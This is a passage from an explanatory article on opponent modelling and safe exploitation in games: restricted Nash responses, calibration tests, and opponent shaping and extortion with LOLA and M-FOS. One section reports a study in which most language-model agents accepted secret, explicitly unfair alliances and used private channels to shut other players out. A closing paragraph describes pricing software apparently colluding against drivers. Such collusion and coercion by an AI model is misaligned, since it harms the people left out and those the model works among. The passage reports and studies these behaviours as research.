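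Each method did better in its own tournament with no model than with either fixed model. Tree search did best with a model of its rival as planning the same way. This is less surprising given that more than half of the programs in its tournament used tree search. The same model had slightly worsened its results against the cautious rival. A player who knows little about the others may therefore do better with a simple, cautious assumption than with a detailed model that doesn't fit them.

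### Limiting the damage from a wrong model

A player can use a model without relying on it completely. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) proposed the *restricted Nash response*. The player assumes that its opponent follows the model with some probability, say 0.75, and otherwise plays whatever would hurt the player most. It then finds an equilibrium of this modified game. A probability of 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and a probability of 1 gives a best response to the model.

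Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player believes its rival plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Against this model, paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25. The best response is therefore to play paper every time, but a rival who expects this can play scissors and always win.

If the player puts a probability of 0.75 on the model, the restricted Nash response is to play rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. The player then earns an average of 2/3 × 0.25 = 1/6 if the model is right. If the rival always plays scissors, the player wins a third of the rounds and loses two thirds, for an average loss of 1/3. The average loss is the same if the rival always plays paper.

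| Strategy | Rock, paper, scissors | Average gain if the model is right | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Best response a third of the time, otherwise equilibrium | 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Restricted Nash response | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Best response | 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

A strategy's *exploitability* is its worst average loss. Mixing the best response with the equilibrium carries the same risk as the restricted Nash response but gains only half as much, because it sometimes plays scissors, which does badly against a rival who favours rock. If the model is right three quarters of the time and the rival plays the most damaging counter-strategy the rest of the time, the restricted response earns 0.75 × 1/6 − 0.25 × 1/3, or about 0.04 a round, while always playing paper loses about 0.06.

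Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em. They modelled several poker programs, computed a counter-strategy to each, and played each counter-strategy against all the programs. The table shows the results for three of the models in thousandths of a small bet per hand; for comparison, a player who always folds loses 750.

| Modelled program | Strategy | Against the modelled program | Average against all eight programs |
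|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | Best response | 137 | −129 |
| | Restricted Nash response | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | Best response | 2,170 | −142 |
| | Restricted Nash response | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | Best response | 1,048 | −148 |
| | Restricted Nash response | 293 | 46 |

A near-equilibrium program won an average of 56 against the same eight programs, including 36 against PsOpti4, 93 against A60 and 41 against A80. The restricted responses won much more than the near-equilibrium program did against the programs they were designed to exploit, and still made money on average against the whole group. The best responses lost to almost every program except their targets.

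How much a player must risk to exploit an opponent more fully depends on the game. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that in this game, any reduction in what a player misses when its belief about the opponent is right adds at least as much to what it risks when the belief is wrong. The trade-off can be better in poker. In a very small version of poker, Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found that a restricted response to one weak opponent got 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

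Li and Huang also had their program check each strategy before using it. The program looks for actions that the opponent chooses clearly more or less often than an equilibrium player would, and computes a restricted response to them. It then calculates the most that any opponent could win against that response, and plays the response only if that amount is within a fixed limit. This calculation doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the program's winnings but can't raise its expected losses above the limit.

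Against 24 test opponents, the program gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waited until its winnings showed that exploitation worked. An opponent could exploit a fixed mixture of equilibrium and best response, based on the same observations, for 13.6 times the limit.

Another approach is to risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm had once conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without putting the guaranteed result of equilibrium play at risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that this was wrong. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe how the method works. The player keeps a running balance, starting at zero, and updates it after every round:

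new balance = old balance + expected payoff against the opponent's move − value of the game

The value of the game is the payoff that an equilibrium strategy guarantees. The player's balance is the expected payoff it has accumulated above that value, so lucky wins don't add to it. The player may use an exploitative strategy only if the strategy's exploitability is no greater than the balance.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the balance never grows, because an equilibrium player averages zero whatever the rival does. Suppose the game has a fourth move that loses 0.5 to each of the other three. If the rival plays it once, the balance rises to 0.5. The player can then safely use the restricted response, which risks 1/3, but not the best response, which risks 1. If the rival plays scissors against the restricted response, the balance falls to 0.17 and the player must return to equilibrium.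 If the rival plays rock, the balance rises to 1.17 and the player can safely play paper every time.

These guarantees apply to two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In Diplomacy, the worst case for France is that all six other players attack it together, so no strategy guarantees it much. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) extends the idea behind restricted Nash responses to games with more players and partly shared interests. Jeary and Turrini suggest measuring safety against the worst result of whatever strategy a player started with.

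An informal version of the balance could still help A. Each support from B was worth 2 to A, and A would lose 3 by trusting B wrongly. After two supports, A has gained 4, so even if B was only pretending and A loses 3, A is still better off than if B had never helped. But this only limits the damage. If the probability that B is a true ally is 0.49, A would still lose on average by trusting B.

### Tests to pass before relying on a reading

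A player can begin by checking whether its probabilities are *calibrated*. If it gives a probability of 0.8 to many alliances, about 80% of them should turn out to be real. This is easy to check in Avalon, where players learn each other's roles after the game. In Diplomacy, the observer first has to define what counts as an alliance, such as two players who help each other and don't attack for the next two years. Suppose a player looks back at 100 of its judgments:

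| Probability given | Judgments | Real alliances | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |

This player is overconfident. If it follows the rule with a threshold of 0.75, it will trust others when its estimate is 0.80, but only 65% of them are allies, so it will lose an average of 0.40 each time. Even at 0.95 it only breaks even. Twenty judgments are too few to be sure about the third row, but a player whose estimates of 0.95 were correct would get a result as bad as the last row only about once in 400 sets of 20.

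Calibration isn't enough by itself. Half of the 100 alliances were real, so someone who always answered 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but learn nothing about any particular player. Their mean squared error would be 0.25, and this player's is only slightly better at 0.23. It could lower the error to 0.22 by replacing its estimates with the shares in the last column, though it should check those shares on new games first.

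The next comparison is with a model that uses only the current board. If this simpler model predicts attacks just as well, the history of supports and signals has added nothing. This baseline can be strong, since DipNet improved only slightly when it was given the previous turn's orders. Petran and Edelkamp found a similar effect when they gave both versions of their program a running map of where the food and the rival probably were. When the programs could see five squares, the map cut the opponent model's average advantage against the greedy rival from 0.96 pieces of food to 0.04. When they could see only two, the advantage fell from 0.90 to 0.60. Most of the advantage in the five-square case had therefore come from comparing the model with a program that lacked basic information. In Avalon, the equivalent baseline is a program like LogicBot, which uses only the mission results to work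 out which deals are possible.

The test games should also include players who help others by accident, like the decoys in the poker experiments. Suppose three of the 21 pairs in a Diplomacy game are allied, and a method flags 90% of allied pairs and 10% of the others. On average, it will flag 2.7 allied pairs and 1.8 unallied ones. Now suppose six of the unallied pairs include a player who often supports neighbours for no particular reason, and the method flags half of those six. The average number of false alarms rises to 4.2, so most of the flagged pairs are not allied.

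Finally, the player should test its model on people it has never seen. Holding back some games isn't enough if the same players appear in the games used to build the model, because it may have learned their personal habits. Johanson and colleagues tried a version of this test with two poker programs that other teams had developed independently. A player that switched between restricted responses to four familiar programs beat the new programs by more than a near-equilibrium player did. A player that switched between best responses did poorly against the new programs. It had also done well on average against the familiar ones, but only because it won so much from one of them.

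Human strangers are a harder test, since they may use different conventions or none. People may also play differently if they know that one player is a program, so testers should tell them as much as players will know when the program is in actual use.

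## What a player who predicts others can do to them

France can use its model of England to find a victim as well as an ally. In the earlier example, France worked out when England would be tempted to take an empty Brest. France can work out in the same way when England has left London empty out of trust, and how badly England could retaliate.

A player can also exploit what others tend to overlook. Dharna and colleagues report that when Diplodocus played Germany in no-press Diplomacy, it often built fleets early and left its border with France weak. Zijlstra recalls that most French players had a chance to attack but didn't, because they thought a Germany with many fleets was no threat to them.

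Prediction also helps players decide whom to exclude. In Matching, two players who expect the third to keep choosing left can both choose right and share the whole point, leaving the most predictable player with nothing.

Threats depend on prediction too. Suppose that in a game with messages, England tells France to leave Belgium or face a joint attack with Germany. Leaving would lower France's chance of winning by 4 percentage points, and the attack would lower it by 10. France should give in if it thinks England is more than 40% likely to carry out the threat. If England knows that France puts this probability at 60%, England can demand any concession that lowers France's chance of winning by up to 6 points.

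*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) treats this as a general problem. Players often need to understand each other's beliefs, preferences and strategies to cooperate, but understanding someone's weaknesses also helps a player coerce them.

### Influencing how another player learns

Besides predicting another player's next move, a player can choose actions to influence how that player learns. This is called *opponent shaping*. For example, England might leave Brest alone for several turns so that France gets used to leaving it empty.

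Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method of this kind, called LOLA, and tested it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, X's first:

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| X defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, whatever the other player does. Each program's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round.

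A *naive learner* adjusts these probabilities in whatever direction would raise its score against the other player's current policy. It treats the other player as fixed. A LOLA agent also works out how the other player is about to adjust:

naive learner improves: value of (own policy, other's current policy)

LOLA improves: value of (own policy, other's policy after its next adjustment)

If a LOLA agent starts to cooperate more often after the other player has cooperated, it may gain nothing at once, but the other player's next adjustment will be towards cooperation. Two naive learners usually ended up defecting all the time and averaged −1.98 a round. Two LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat in 81% of cases and averaged −1.06, close to the −1 they would get if both always cooperated.

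According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), LOLA requires knowledge of how the other player learns and accounts only for its immediate effect on that learning. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, designed M-FOS to avoid both weaknesses. M-FOS treats each repeated game as one step in a longer game. Before each step it receives both players' latest policies and chooses its own next policy, and it learns to maximise its total score over 100 steps. It can therefore accept a lower score early to make the other player easier to exploit later.

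Lu and colleagues had the programs play each other, with these average scores:

| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

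LOLA scored higher than the naive learner it played against, but that learner still scored higher than it would have against another naive learner. LOLA scored highest with a partner that could predict as well as it could, while M-FOS scored highest with a partner that couldn't predict it, and left that partner worse off than constant defection would have.

However, M-FOS does not always exploit its partner. It mostly arrived at tit-for-tat with copies of itself, after training that began with naive learners and gradually replaced them with copies. Its result against LOLA also depended on the training method. The table gives the better result of two methods. With the other, M-FOS and LOLA scored −1.03 and −1.02, about the same as for constant cooperation.

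### Why a simple learner gives in to extortion

M-FOS had rediscovered a form of extortion that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner rewards the other player for cooperating, but keeps most of the benefit. With the payoffs above, X can do this with a simple policy:

- If Y cooperated in the last round, cooperate with probability 0.8.
- If Y defected in the last round, defect.

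Each time Y cooperates, it loses 1 point and X receives 2. In return, X is 80% likely to cooperate in the next round, which gives Y an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. Y therefore gains an average of 0.6 points by cooperating. X loses an average of 0.8 points when it returns the cooperation, so its average gain is 1.2.

| How often Y cooperates | Y's average score | X's average score |
|---|---|---|
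| Never | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Half the time | −1.7 | −1.4 |
| Always | −1.4 | −0.8 |

However often Y cooperates, X gains twice as much as Y does. A naive learner in Y's position will keep cooperating more often, because each increase raises its own score. It treats X's policy as fixed, so it never considers that refusing to cooperate might lead X to offer better terms.

X could offer even less. Y benefits from cooperating as long as X cooperates in return more than half the time. If X did so 60% of the time, Y would still gain by always cooperating, but would average −1.8 while X averaged −0.6. A better model of Y lets X get closer to the point where Y would stop cooperating.

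A player who can predict an extortioner can still be extorted. Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a program that was given M-FOS's next policy in advance and calculated the best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, because the best response to a fixed policy of extortion is to cooperate.

Y has to recognise that X can learn too. If Y always defects, it loses 0.6 a round compared with giving in, but X loses 1.2. Suppose that after ten rounds of this X switches to tit-for-tat and the two then cooperate. Y lost about 6 points by refusing, but its average score per round rises from −1.4 to −1, so it recovers the loss in 15 rounds. If X never changes its policy, Y loses points by refusing and gains nothing in return.

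The naive learner scored −2.14 against M-FOS, which extortion alone can't explain, since Y can always get at least −2 by defecting. In one run that Lu and colleagues show, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched between extortion and outright defection. The learner adjusted too slowly, so it was often still cooperating when M-FOS defected. In the earlier example, B exploited A similarly by attacking after every two supports.

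M-FOS had access to the other player's whole policy in these games, which no Diplomacy player has. But Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, got a similar result with a program that used only its own payoffs and the moves in its own games. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the program in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the games with the program using its final policy throughout, the learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The learner's high rate of cooperation therefore depended on the program continually changing its policy. When paired with a copy of itself, the program ended up cooperating 99.8% of the time.

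Two players who each try to force the other to yield can do much worse than two naive learners. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. In Lu and colleagues' version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves takes 1 point from the other driver, and both lose 100 if they crash. Two naive learners averaged about 0, while two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because both kept going straight.

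### Language models offered an unfair alliance

Shaping experiments show what a program can learn to do when rewarded only for its own score. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) asked whether language models that were free to refuse would agree to gain an advantage at other players' expense.

The researchers used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing unless someone cleans a polluted river. Players can also briefly freeze others nearby. The researchers offered a player either a private channel to one other player or private strategic advice for the two of them. They told the player explicitly that this would be secret and unfair to the others. A player who accepted named a partner, and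 the alliance formed only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both openly unfair offers at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the wording didn't mention unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90%, and Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the advice 49%. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer but accepted the neutral one. When the wording included ethical concerns, the larger models accepted at most 16% of the time, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time.

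The models' instructions to maximise their survival and points explain only part of this. Without them, GPT-4.1 accepted the advice 14% of the time instead of 100%, but it still always accepted the channel. The eight models with downloadable weights accepted as often without the instructions as with them.

Poor predictions sometimes prevented harm. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of advice, but it chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases, and Claude always refused, so only 3% of these alliances formed. GPT-4.1 would have colluded more successfully if it had predicted the other players better.

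Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models play with the alliances in place. In Liar's Bar, allies with a private channel challenged others' claims 30.7% of the time, compared with 97.6% without one, and most of their messages included promises not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. In Cleanup, the excluded players almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing others, and their total scores largely stopped growing, probably because the allies kept freezing them.

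The table shows how equally the four players shared the rewards. A score of 1 means equal shares. If two allies split everything and the other two got nothing, the score would be 0.5.

| Game | No alliance | Private advice | Private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.694 | 0.595 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.786 | 0.670 |

The private channel is better evidence of what the models would do by themselves, because allies in Liar's Bar received explicit advice not to challenge each other. The researchers also offered the models an alliance, so the models didn't have to find allies by watching moves. The experiment therefore shows more about their willingness to exclude others than about their skill at identifying who would help them do it.

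### Is better prediction good for the other players?

Players who want the same thing can still fail if they can't predict each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one language model to follow the US practice of moving right for emergency vehicles and another to follow an Indian practice of moving left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues say modelling other players can be critical when there is little or no communication.

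Foerster and colleagues also found that cooperation depended on good information about the other player. In their game, two players collect coins of two colours, and taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player. LOLA agents that could read each other's policies chose their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer the policies from moves, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from picking up coins at random.

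Players with conflicting interests can use better prediction against each other. Hammond and colleagues expect AI systems with shared goals to coordinate better as they become more capable. But they warn that more capable systems may make conflict and collusion worse, because those problems come from what the players want.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate will usually do more good than harm, though they say this depends on the circumstances. They argue that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when two chess players both train, while improvements in cooperation add up. They also argue that larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than smaller, exploitative ones in evolution and in human history.

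The experiments only partly support the argument about coercion. M-FOS exploited naive learners but cooperated with its copies, as one would expect if equal skill cancels out. In Chicken, however, the LOLA agents were equally skilled and both lost heavily. Dafoe and colleagues accept that the argument works best when coercion transfers wealth without destroying it. They add that mutual deterrence can also limit destruction, but it didn't for the LOLA agents. Equal skill may also fail to protect a third player if the other two use theirs to exclude that player.

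A stronger reply is that defences against exploitation also need prediction. Kramár and colleagues' Sanctioning Agents have to work out which orders will hurt a player who broke a contract. Investigators need a model of ordinary play to detect collusion in poker, and before France can safely leave Brest empty, it has to estimate how tempted England would be to attack. Players who gave up modelling others would lose these protections, and anyone who kept modelling could exploit them more easily.

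Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. For example, a contract that needs both players' consent may be safer than a way for one player to bind itself, because binding itself could also make that player's threats more believable. The offer in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment also needed both partners' consent, but the players who would lose from it were not asked.

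### From simple games to Diplomacy and markets

The shaping experiments gave programs much better conditions for exploiting other players than Diplomacy does. M-FOS could influence the same learner over 100 repeated games. In Diplomacy, England may have only a few turns to influence France, and France may not change its habits until the next game.

The experiments with LOLA, M-FOS and Lee and colleagues' program also had only two players, so the victim could not look for a better partner. Suppose Y could leave X and average −1.3 with someone else. X would then have to return Y's cooperation at least 85% of the time to stop Y from leaving. If a reliable tit-for-tat partner were available, X could not profit from extortion at all. An extortioner in Diplomacy would therefore also need to keep its victim isolated, so it is important to know who else might help the victim.

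Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that opponent shaping was still limited to fairly simple agents and games and had not really transferred to language models or practical settings. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* studied it in language models later that year. Larger games remain difficult. In the coin game, Lee and colleagues' program did not learn to shape its opponent and behaved like an ordinary learner.

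Some evidence from real markets suggests that software can benefit its users at others' expense without exchanging messages. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from 2017. Where two stations competed, adopting the software raised profit margins by 28%, at drivers' expense. The results suggest that the programs had learned to collude, but we can't tell from higher margins whether they did so by predicting how their competitors would learn.
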